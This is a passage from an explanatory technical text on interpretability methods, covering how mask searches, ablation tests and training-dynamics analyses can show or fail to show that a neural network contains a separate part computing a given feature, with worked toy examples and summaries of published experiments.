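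Parameter decomposition has a clear advantage for testing the claim because its search doesn't use labels for the feature. The tester uses labels only afterward, to look for a piece that matches the feature. With 10,000 pieces, there is a real risk that some will match by chance. If each piece had a 50% chance of agreeing with the feature on each input, about ten pieces would agree on all of 10 test inputs. With 20 inputs, the expected number falls to 0.01. But real pieces don't respond at random, and many track properties that tend to accompany the feature. The tester should therefore choose the piece using one set of inputs and test it on another.

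### How a search can create what it finds

A mask can turn a unit that computes one thing into a detector for another. The unit ReLU(a + b + c − 1) counts how many of its three inputs are 1 and subtracts one, without going below 0. It gives 1 for the input 1, 1, 0, but also for 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, so it doesn't compute "a and b". Setting the weight from c to zero leaves ReLU(a + b − 1), which is h1 from the eight-input network. Removing only the weight from b gives "a and c", and removing only the weight from a gives "b and c". A mask search would find a perfect detector for whichever of the three the tester asked for, although the original unit computed none of them. Here, reading the unit's activity in the intact network would show the mistake. It is harder to see in a large network, where the mask may combine pieces of many units to form the detector.

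An early experiment shows how far selection can go without any training of the weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave image networks random weights and never changed them. Each weight had a score, and the subnetwork consisted of the weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent changed only the scores, raising a weight's score when its contribution to the next unit would reduce the loss. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, keeping 30% of the weights gave these results:

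| Network | Weights used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
| ResNet-101, random weights, 30% kept | 13 million | 72.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |

The subnetwork of the random Wide ResNet-50 was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. It was less accurate than a trained Wide ResNet-50, so training the weights still helped. These accuracies were measured on validation images, so the subnetwork had learned something general about photographs, and all of that learning came from choosing which weights to keep. Testing a mask on new inputs therefore doesn't rule out that the search created the function.

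Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the result to the number of subnetworks. If each of S subnetworks had an independent chance q of being good enough, the chance that none of them was good enough would be (1 − q)^S, which shrinks towards zero as S grows, for any q above zero. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, widening the network improved the subnetwork even when the subnetwork kept the same number of weights, which fits this explanation.

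Counting the information a mask can hold also shows the danger. Choosing 1,000 weights out of 10,000 takes about 4,700 bits, while the yes-or-no labels of 1,000 examples contain at most 1,000 bits, so in principle the mask could encode all the labels several times over. Whether a search can use that capacity depends on the network, but keeping the mask small does not necessarily prevent the search from fitting the labels.

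The problem also arises in language networks. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by applying a different mask for each layer to a single set of random weights. On one translation benchmark, it scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With a fixed, already trained embedding layer (the layer that turns words into numbers), it scored 34.14, which was 98% of a small trained transformer's score. Detecting a single feature should be easier than translating, so it is unsurprising that several masks Lepori and colleagues found in trained networks did no better than masks in random ones.

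Searches that use no labels can also find convincing structure in an untrained network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often treat the latents as candidate features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Another language model then described what each latent responded to. The team scored each description by how well it helped a language model tell correctly marked words from incorrectly marked ones.

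The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. A further control gave each occurrence of a word a new random list of numbers instead of its usual one, and the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that much of the result comes from giving a word the same numbers each time it occurs. If a layer's activity is x = Dz, where z lists the few input properties that are present, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same few properties in different directions. Heap and colleagues also show in toy networks that random layers may make activity sparser.

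In the random models, latents tended to fire on one word or a handful, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth, whereas latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which trained networks yielded much more meaningful structure than random ones, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Their result weakens the case for treating a high interpretability score as evidence that training produced a feature, especially a feature tied to a single word, since a random network can preserve the word's identity from its input.

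### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if training did put the function into the network, a search may return only one of many subnetworks that pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues studied a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, that computed XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit in it as a network of its own and found 85 that also computed XOR perfectly.

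They then tried to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit of each circuit, so that the gates matched the units' activity and together computed XOR. They found 45,543 such assignments, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Starting from the algorithm also gave more than one answer. Two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates both passed a swap test with perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network's activity in 159 ways.

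As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates together reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

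These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, so many of the 85 may be small variations on each other. Each circuit also ran with the rest of the network removed, as the counting unit did when it became a detector for "a and b", so some may compute XOR only because of what the search cut away. It is not known whether large language models have the same problem, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale should show why.

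Breaking ties by choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it's hard to see why one extra unit should make an explanation false. A better approach is to make the test stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole state of the network, including a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also consider a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network's behaviour.

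If there are several candidates, some part may still compute the feature, but there is less reason to think that a particular mask is *the* part that does. Finding a perfect circuit is therefore weak evidence about how the intact network works.

### Controls

The tester can guard against these problems by repeating the search where it should fail and by comparing the candidate with other parts. These two controls rule out different explanations of a good result.

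| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same search on an untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the search are enough to produce the detector |
| Same search on a network trained on another task | Any network trained on these inputs would contain the necessary pieces |
| Same search for an arbitrary function | The search can build almost any detector from these weights |
| Random parts of equal size | Any part of that size would do as well |
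| Repeated searches on the same network | The choice of part depends on chance in the search |
| Same search after retraining from new random weights | The part appeared by accident in one training run |

Suppose a mask search finds a contact detector that is 95% accurate on a balanced test set, in a network trained on a rule that involves contact. The same search reaches 70% on an untrained network and 93% on a network trained only to name the colours of the shapes. Training on pictures of shapes then accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained network, and training on the contact rule adds only two points. Both trained networks probably learned generally useful pieces, such as edge detectors, which the search combined into a contact detector. The 95% accuracy therefore doesn't show that the rule led the network to develop one.

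The untrained network has to be a fair comparison. In the ImageNet experiments, drawing the random weights from a normal distribution instead of giving them all the same size lowered the best subnetwork's accuracy from 73.3% to 67.95%. A badly scaled random network could make a weak candidate look good by comparison. To avoid this, Heap and colleagues included random models in which each weight matrix had the same mean and variance as in the trained model. The tester should also give the control search as many steps as the main one and tune its settings as carefully.

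Random labels are a poor choice for the arbitrary function if the search is scored on new inputs, because no search can predict those inputs' labels. The function should follow a rule that is about as hard to learn as the feature and is true equally often, but that the network had no reason to compute. For pictures of two shapes, the rule could be "the larger shape is to the left of the smaller one". If the search finds this nearly as well as it finds contact, we learn little about the network from its success with contact. In the example of the counting unit, a search for "a and c" would reveal the problem, since it succeeds as easily as the search for "a and b".

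Random parts of equal size should have the same number of weights in each layer as the candidate. If the candidate does better than 99 such parts, size alone is an unlikely explanation, because a random part would beat 99 others only once in 100 times. But this control is weak evidence about whether the search created the function, because the search chose the candidate from a vast number of parts, while the random parts were drawn without a search. The component-level circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* passed this kind of test but still weren't specific to their tasks.

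The tester can compare repeated searches on one network by dividing the number of weights that two masks share by the number that appear in either. Csordás and colleagues used this measure to compare masks for different tasks. If two masks each keep a fraction p of the weights at random, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p), which is 5% for masks that keep a tenth of the weights and 33% for masks that keep half. The tester should compare masks layer by layer, since masks that merely favour the same layers will overlap more than expected by chance. If the overlap is low, the tester can't present one mask as the only location of the detector, but the detector may still be present in several copies.

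Masks from networks trained from different random weights can't be compared weight by weight, because hidden units have no fixed order. The seventh unit in one network may do the job of the twentieth in another. The tester should instead measure how well the search does in each network relative to that network's own controls, and compare those results. If the search beats the controls in three of ten networks, training on this task sometimes produces the detector. That result is compatible with a claim about one of those three networks, but it counts against a claim that the task reliably produces the detector.

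## Running the part alone and removing it

After identifying a candidate part, the tester can run two tests on the frozen network. The isolation test checks whether the part is self-sufficient by switching off the rest of the network. The removal test checks whether the part is separable by switching off only that part and measuring what the network can no longer do.

The eight-input network from the first section, with output h1 + 2·h2, is small enough to test by hand. Its output is odd exactly when a and b are both 1, and at least 2 exactly when c is 1, so the tester can read both functions from it.

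| | "a and b" correct | c correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| h1 alone | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| h1 removed | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

A score of six out of eight understates the damage. Without h1 the output is never odd, so the network misses both inputs with a = b = 1. It gets the other six right only because their answer is "no", so the tester should report recall here too.

This network has only two hidden units, so running h1 alone is the same as removing h2, and the table covers both removals. Removing h1 harms only "a and b", and removing h2 harms only c. Neuropsychologists, who apply the same logic to patients with brain damage, call this pattern a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than either removal alone, because one function may be more fragile than the other. Suppose removing any tenth of a network's weights ruined function A and barely affected function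 B. Removing a supposed "part for A" would then seem to confirm the claim. Only removing a supposed "part for B" would reveal the mistake, because that would also ruin A.

Neither test can replace the other. A part may do well alone because the mask created the detector, or because the part is a spare that the network never uses. Removing a part may destroy a function by cutting a connection the function needs, even if the part computes nothing by itself.

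### Backups

Suppose training had produced two copies of h1, each with an output weight of ½. The first section described each copy as self-sufficient but not separable, but that depends on the readout. Removing one copy lowers the output for 1, 1, 0 from 1 to ½. If the tester subtracts 2c from the output and answers "yes" above ¼, either copy passes alone and removing either leaves the function intact. If the tester raises the threshold to ¾, neither copy passes alone and removing either destroys the function.

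In that example the output at least changes, so a tester who looks at the numbers as well as the yes-or-no answers will notice. Some backups keep the output exactly the same. For example, if we add a unit g = ReLU(a + b − 1 − h1) to the original network, with an output weight of 1, g is 0 on all eight inputs while h1 is working. If the tester removes h1, g becomes ReLU(a + b − 1) and replaces it, so the output doesn't change on any input. Removing g alone doesn't change it either. Each unit therefore looks useless when removed alone, even though removing both changes the output.

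The isolation test is also misleading here, because g detects the feature perfectly when run alone but never activates in the intact network. The tester should also record a part's activity in the intact network. Removing each pair of units in turn would reveal the backup, but 1,000 units make 499,500 pairs. A quicker check is to remove only the candidate and look for units whose activity changes to match the feature. This would find g, but not a second copy of h1 that was already active.

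When a function has a backup, separability may hold for a group of units and for none of its members.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Switching off a unit means replacing its activity with another value, usually zero, the unit's mean over a reference set of inputs, or its activity on another input drawn at random (a resampled value). For h1 the mean is ¼, because two of the eight inputs turn it on.

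| Replacement for h1 | Output (correct value: 2c, or 2c + 1 if "a and b" holds) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2c | 0.25 |
| Mean | 2c + ¼ | 0.1875 |
| Resampled | 2c + 1 one time in four, otherwise 2c | 0.375 |

Setting h1 to zero works well here because h1 is 0 whenever the feature is absent. Suppose instead that the unit's activity were 5 without the feature and 6 with it, and the output had a bias of −5 to compensate. The network would compute the same function, but setting the unit to zero would lower every output by 5 or 6, so no output would reach 2 and the network would lose c as well. The removal would wrongly suggest that the unit serves both functions. Replacing the unit with its mean, 5.25, gives the same outputs as in the table.

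The mean can also mislead, because the unit may never take that value. If a unit is always −1 or +1 and averages 0, a later unit that uses only the first unit's absolute value normally receives 1 but now receives 0. Resampling avoids this by using only values the unit actually takes. But it gives the rest of the network definite information about the wrong input, which is why resampling has the largest error in the table.

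When the part has several units, the tester should take all the resampled values from the same input. In the second small network, where ReLU(a + b − c − 1) and ReLU(a + b + c − 2) share the computation, the two units are never on together. If the tester draws their values separately, both are on in one draw out of 64, and their sum is then 2, which no real input produces.

Some layers cause problems whatever replaces the removed parts. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, rescales activity using averages stored during training, which no longer match the activity once most of the network is removed. Lepori and colleagues replaced it with a version that computes new averages for each image.

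### Features supplied from upstream

A claim that a part computes a feature alone also has to specify what counts as the part and what counts as its input. A part in the tenth layer takes its inputs from the ninth. If the test keeps the earlier layers, the result may be due to them, but switching them off leaves the part without the inputs it needs.

Suppose the eight-input network had an extra unit p = ReLU(a + b − 1) in an earlier layer, and h1 copied p. With p in place, h1 matches the indicator function on all eight inputs. Removing h1 makes the network lose "a and b" but not c. So h1 passes both tests even though it computes nothing. A tester can detect this by applying the same readout to the part's inputs, where p already gives the answer. The tester can then add p to the part, or restate the claim as one about what h1 passes on.

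### Two additions in one network

Csordás and colleagues ran both tests in an early experiment from 2020. They trained networks to add two pairs of two-digit numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. The sums were modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. They used a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps and carries a memory from one step to the next. The feedforward network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, so it received one pair at a time, with the other pair's inputs set to zero.

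In a second experiment, the networks either added or multiplied two numbers, again modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which one to perform.

Csordás and colleagues trained a mask for each function and ran the network with only the weights the mask selected. They then inverted the mask to remove that part and keep the rest. The table gives average accuracies in percent over ten runs, where chance is 1%.

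| Part | Alone: own function | Alone: other function | Removed: own function | Removed: other function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward, pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM, pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM, pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 |
| Feedforward, addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Feedforward, multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM, addition | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
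| LSTM, multiplication | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All eight parts pass the isolation test perfectly, but removing them shows a clear double dissociation only for the two pairs of numbers. Using the isolation test alone would therefore overstate how many functions have their own separate part. In the feedforward network that adds and multiplies, removing the addition part hurts addition far more than multiplication, but removing the multiplication part ruins both. In the LSTM, removing either part ruins both operations.

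The two kinds of network also failed differently when a part ran alone on the wrong operation. The feedforward network's addition part added the numbers even when the input indicated multiplication. The LSTM's parts mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which fits the evidence from removal that its two operations are more entangled.

A removal test can fail even when only some of the weights are shared, because inverting a mask removes everything the mask kept, including weights that both functions need. The multiplication mask was much larger than the addition mask, and the two overlapped most in the input and output layers, so removing the multiplication part probably also removed connections that addition relies on.

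To find weights that serve only one function, the tester can train a mask on everything except that function and see which weights the mask removes. Csordás and colleagues did this with networks that sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They trained the mask on nine classes and kept the output layer's connections to the tenth. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple network, and by almost 100% for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the simple network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against a blue background.

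The double-addition networks also contained backups. With its part for pair 1 removed, the feedforward network still got 20% of those sums right, twenty times the chance rate. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the part's hidden-layer weights and left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. When they cut the input and output layers down to the weights kept by a mask for the full task, the feedforward network scored 7% on the removed pair and 62% on the other. They suggest that the networks contain several subnetworks that can each do the sums fairly well, but they say the cause is unclear. So the part for pair 1 can add, but the network doesn't depend on that part's hidden-layer weights while the full input and output layers remain in place.

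To check whether masking had changed the computation, they also masked about half of a network's layers and left the others intact. If the masked layers had started to pass on different signals, the intact layers should have failed. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked; a smaller version of the same network didn't have the problem. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network combined several pathways and that the mask cut some of them halfway. This check is a useful addition to an isolation test because it shows whether the rest of the network can still use what the part does.

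### Specialisation without reuse

Csordás and colleagues designed double addition to encourage sharing. Both pairs need the same operation on the same kinds of numbers, so one adder could handle both. But the masks for the two pairs had few weights in common, even in an LSTM that received the pairs one after the other. To check that mask training could detect sharing, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the input to the hidden layers didn't indicate which pair it came from. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

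They conclude that networks tend to learn different functions in different weights, at least in the hidden layers, but learn the same function twice when it is needed in two places. How much two functions shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on how similar they were. They suggest that sharing an adder is difficult because the network would have to route either pair of numbers into it, and ordinary weights can't easily move information without also transforming it.

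Two further experiments fit this conclusion. In one, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a new shuffle for each task. Retraining the first layer would have been enough to handle each new shuffle, but as long as free weights remained, later tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones. In the other, networks learned to translate a full set of commands, such as "jump twice", into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues then trained a mask on a set in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other actions appeared in combinations. The masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump". They take this as evidence that the network has separate weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule. This may go too far, because the mask could also have removed connections that carry "jump" into a shared mechanism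 for "twice".

A network that uses information about contact at two points in its computation may have two contact detectors instead of reusing one. Removing one detector might then affect only one of those uses.

### Inside and touching

Lepori and colleagues (2023) tested functions that had no training labels of their own, unlike those in Csordás and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Each training example had four pictures. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touched it. The network had to pick out the fourth, which broke this rule, so chance accuracy was 25%. It turned each picture into a list of numbers and chose the picture whose list was least similar to the others.

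The labels identified only the odd picture, not whether the shapes in each picture touched. They therefore did not directly train the network to detect contact both when one shape is inside the other and when it is not. A network could also do the task without such a detector, by learning a single template for "inside and touching" and choosing the picture that fits it worst. But the labels do contain some information about contact, because when the odd picture has one shape inside the other without touching it, only contact distinguishes that picture from the other three.

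To find a contact subnetwork, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a new task. The shapes touched in all three ordinary pictures, whether or not one was inside the other, and didn't touch in the odd one. They then used two test sets. In the contact set, the odd picture had one shape inside the other but not touching it, and in the inside set, its shapes touched but neither was inside the other. A contact detector running alone should do well on the contact set and badly on the inside set, and the network without it should do the reverse. A subnetwork that computes the whole rule should do well on both.

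Neither test set includes pictures that lack both properties, so these sets can't distinguish "touching" from "touching, or not inside". The mask's training task does include such pictures, and Lepori and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy on it, which rules out that the subnetwork computes "touching, or not inside".

They studied three rules for pictures with two kinds of image network, ResNet50 and the wider Wide ResNet50. The third property, number, was whether a picture had the same number of shapes as the others. For each rule and architecture they trained three networks, then three masks for each half of the rule in every network. A vision transformer never reached 90% accuracy on any rule, so they left it out. (One of the ResNet50s trained on "inside and in contact" reached only 75.9%.)

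When run alone, each subnetwork did significantly better on its own function than on the other in every case. Removing a subnetwork gave mixed results, and the table shows where the effects on the two functions differed significantly at the 5% level.

| Rule | Function removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and contact | Contact | No | Yes |
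| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| Number and contact | Number | No | No |

For "inside and in contact", only one of the four removals had a significant effect. The best-supported detector is the one for contact in networks trained on number and contact, where removal worked in both architectures. In two of the three ResNet50s, the contact masks kept between 31% and 42% of the eligible weights, while the number masks kept less than 3%. These counts don't really support Lepori and colleagues' description of the contact detector as small.

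A "No" in the table can mean that removal ruined both functions, which would indicate shared weights, or that it harmed neither, which would indicate a backup. The test compares the accuracies on the two functions after removal, and the difference is close to zero in either case, so a tester should look at each accuracy separately. Lepori and colleagues trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, because dropout makes networks more robust to removal. That choice makes backups less likely, and removal might have weaker effects in a network trained with dropout. But among the photograph classifiers of Csordás and colleagues, those trained with dropout lost more accuracy on a class when its own weights were removed.

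Lepori and colleagues also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammatical agreement. One rule, for example, required a singular subject with a singular verb, and its two halves were the number of the subject and the number of the verb. Removal had significant effects for the subject, for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and for the nouns those pronouns refer to, but not for the verb. Starting from a pretrained model made the separation clearer and more consistent. Some subnetworks in pretrained models had only about 8,500 of the 12.8 million weights. Pretraining the image networks made no clear difference.

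### What the controls support

The appendices report the same experiments on untrained networks. For ResNet50, the isolation test did not distinguish trained from untrained networks at the 5% level for any of the six functions. The removal test distinguished them for three of the six in ResNet50 and for all four in BERT-Small. Neither test distinguished trained from untrained ResNet50s for the rule "inside and in contact".

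This control is less demanding for removal than it looks, because an untrained network has no learned ability to lose. After removal, the untrained ResNet50s scored at chance on both functions, so the difference between their two scores was zero. Comparing a trained network with them is therefore nearly the same as testing whether its own difference is nonzero, and the same three functions passed both comparisons. A harder test would be to remove a part that the search had found for an arbitrary function in the same trained network.

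The choice of settings also favoured the trained networks. For each network and function, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of mask settings. Among those that reached 90% accuracy, they chose the combination that found the part whose removal best separated the two functions on validation data. They used the same settings on the untrained networks, without tuning the settings separately for those networks.

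Another appendix compares repeated masks for one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". The three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with overlaps of 96% to 99% in each layer. For "number", the overlaps ranged from 13% to 52%. The weights common to all the "inside" masks overlapped with those common to all the "number" masks by only 3% to 12% before the final two layers, and by 24% and 32% in those layers. This is evidence that separate parts of the network compute the two functions, although it is uncertain which part computes "number".

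Training the mask on contact labels weakens the evidence that the network learned a contact detector without being trained to. The isolation result is badly compromised, because the search was optimized to find a contact detector and could assemble one from random weights. The removal result is more informative, because the mask's training never rewarded the remaining weights for preserving "inside". If they still compute "inside" but no longer compute contact, this probably reflects how the trained network separated the two computations. The labels still had some influence on this result through the choice of settings.

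The masks also left some layers intact. In the ResNet50s trained on "inside and in contact", masking began at the third or fourth of the network's four stages. One of the "inside" subnetworks had about 94,000 weights and took its input from earlier, unmasked layers with 1.4 million weights. Removing such a subnetwork may disconnect a detector in an earlier layer without changing the detector itself. A clean removal effect would then still show that the network computes the property separately somewhere, but not that the masked weights compute it.

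### Ten string edits in one transformer

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) later compared more functions within a single network. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, including copy, which returns the string unchanged; echo, which repeats its last symbol; repeat, which gives the whole string twice; and swap, which exchanges the first and last symbols. They used masks to select neurons instead of weights, and replaced the activity of every other neuron with its mean. To check the method, they ran it on four small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered exactly the right neurons.

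They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's, from 0 to 1. Each circuit scored at least 0.90 on its own operation. Several also worked on other operations. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%, but the copy circuit could not perform repeat or echo. This makes sense if the longer operations include copying. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it lay inside the others.

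A circuit's score on another task can be high just because the two operations often give the same answer. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over the whole output, because swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged, but it scored 0.01 on the positions where the two operations give different symbols.

Circuits that shared many neurons did not always share abilities. Most pairs had a neuron overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) had higher overlaps, between 0.36 and 0.42, but were worse at each other's operations than several pairs with less overlap. Circuit size also matters. The circuit for prepend, which puts the second of two strings first, did well on all four operations that take two strings, but it was also the largest, with 39% of the neurons.

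When the search set removed neurons to zero instead of their means, it found circuits of similar size but often with different neurons, even when both kinds of circuit matched the full network well. Mondorf and colleagues calculated the means separately for each operation, and they kept a circuit's original means when they tested it on a different operation. A circuit for copy therefore ran with thousands of removed neurons fixed at values typical of copying, which may partly explain why it kept copying when the input specified a swap.

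Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but the two combined did so with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues took this as a sign that the network is somewhat modular. They did not test whether removing the combined circuit from the full network made it worse at echo, and running parts alone can't establish that the network uses those neurons together for that task.

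## Following the part as it forms during training

Whether a part trained independently depends on the updates that produced its weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient shows when a part can train independently.

### When neurons train independently

Suppose the network's output is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias, aᵢ is its output weight and σ is ReLU. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², the gradient for the incoming weights on one example is

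∂E/∂wᵢ = (f − y) aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) x

Here σ′ is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. The other neurons enter this formula only through f. If the weights start small, f is close to 0 early in training, so the error f − y is close to −y. Each neuron's update then depends only on its own weights, the input and the label, so the neurons train almost independently even though they share an output.

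This changes as f grows. Since f is a sum over all the neurons, each update depends on the output of every active neuron. Once f equals y on an example, that example's gradient is zero for every neuron, even those that didn't help fit it.

Suppose two neurons without biases respond to the same feature, but the first receives it twice as strongly. The only training example has label 1 and gives the first neuron an input of 2 and the second an input of 1. Each neuron's incoming weight starts equal to its output weight, and each neuron initially contributes 0.01 to f. If the training steps are very small, the first contribution grows at a rate of 4(1 − f) times its size and the second at 2(1 − f) times its size. By the time the second has grown by a factor r, the first has grown by r². Training stops when f reaches 1, so 0.01r² + 0.01r = 1 and r ≈ 9.5. The first neuron then contributes 0.905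 and the second 0.095. The second neuron's contribution would have reached 1 if it had trained alone.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − fy) with labels of −1 and 1, couples neurons differently. Its gradient is −y aᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) x while fy is below 1, and zero after that. The size of the error doesn't matter, so other neurons don't affect a neuron's update until fy reaches 1, when updates stop for all neurons at once. The two neurons above would train independently until f reached 1. They would still end at 0.905 and 0.095, because on a single example the hinge loss changes only the speed of training. With many examples, neurons also affect each other by determining which examples still have fy below 1.

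Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. It acts on each neuron separately, but when two neurons share an error, it can eliminate the slower one. In the two-neuron example with squared loss, the weights of a neuron with input p change at a rate of (p(1 − f) − λ) times their size, where 1 − f is the remaining error and λ is the strength of the decay. The first neuron (p = 2) stops changing when the error is λ/2. At that error, the second neuron (p = 1) has a negative rate, λ/2 − λ, so it shrinks towards zero. If trained alone, the second neuron would have settled at a contribution of 1 − λ.

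### A small group that takes over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed individual neurons in a network of this form. Each input was 40 bits, written as −1 or 1, and the label was the product of three of them. This product, the parity of the three bits, is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The network had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons, and nothing in its input marked which three bits determined the label. Merrill and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples with the hinge loss, weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

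The task is hard for gradient descent because knowing only some of the three correct bits doesn't help predict the label. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40, and the product of any wrong three has zero correlation with the label over all inputs, as does any single bit or product of two.

In all five runs, the network first fitted the training examples while its accuracy on new inputs stayed near chance (50%). Much later, that accuracy jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

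To find the neurons responsible, Merrill and colleagues ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and removed them in order, starting with those with the smallest weights. They defined the active subnetwork as the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that gives the same predictions as the full network on every input in a chosen set. This subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude when accuracy on new inputs jumped. It ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs.

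They then traced this final group back through training, along with all the remaining neurons (the complement) and a random group of the same size as the final one. The three groups had similar average norms (a neuron's norm measures the overall size of its weights) until shortly before the jump. Then the norms in the final group rose rapidly, while those of the other neurons slowly decayed. Plots of individual neurons show that the ones that dominated while the network was fitting the training examples grew slightly and then shrank away. The neurons that eventually replaced them had been inactive until their norms rose sharply.

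Merrill and colleagues also ran each group alone and measured how often it agreed with the full network on 100 test inputs. At the jump, the final group began to reproduce the full network's predictions, and the complement's performance then got worse. They describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well. They found the same pattern with weaker weight decay and with the parity of four bits.

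The gradient suggests how the small group could take over. When every training example is beyond the margin, the hinge loss has zero gradient, but weight decay continues. With the learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.01 used here, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by about 0.1% per step, halving it in roughly 700 steps. As f shrinks, examples fall back below the margin and the loss gradient is no longer zero. Neurons that reduce the loss more for their size can then grow, while the others keep shrinking, as in the two-neuron example. This fits Merrill and colleagues' view that weight decay produces the sparsity once the network has fitted the data. They also believe the norm growth probably causes the small group to take over, but they didn't test this, for example by capping those neurons' norms and checking whether the jump still occurred.

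The investigators picked the final group for its large weights, so it was bound to end with larger norms than a random group. Only the timing in the comparison of norms is informative. A stricter test would be to identify the group in one run, predict that the same neurons will form it again, and then start a second run from the same initial weights with the examples in a different order. The agreement test is coarse, because a group that disagreed with the full network on 1% of inputs would still have a 37% chance of agreeing with it on all 100 test inputs.

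A related experiment suggests that the dense subnetwork did more than memorise. Before the jump, a transformer trained on modular addition got some unseen sums right, about as many as it could solve by swapping the two numbers and recalling an answer from training. With division, where swapping changes the answer, it got almost none right.

### What six or eight neurons could compute

Merrill and colleagues show that 2ᵏ neurons can compute the parity of k bits if each detects one pattern of those bits. For three bits that takes eight neurons, which could have these weights:

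| Neuron | Pattern of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| ReLU((x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)/2) | 1, 1, −1 | −1 |
| ReLU((x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2) | 1, −1, 1 | −1 |
| ReLU((−x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2) | −1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| ReLU((x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 1)/2) | 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| ReLU((−x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 1)/2) | −1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| ReLU((−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2) | −1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| ReLU((−x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − 1)/2) | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

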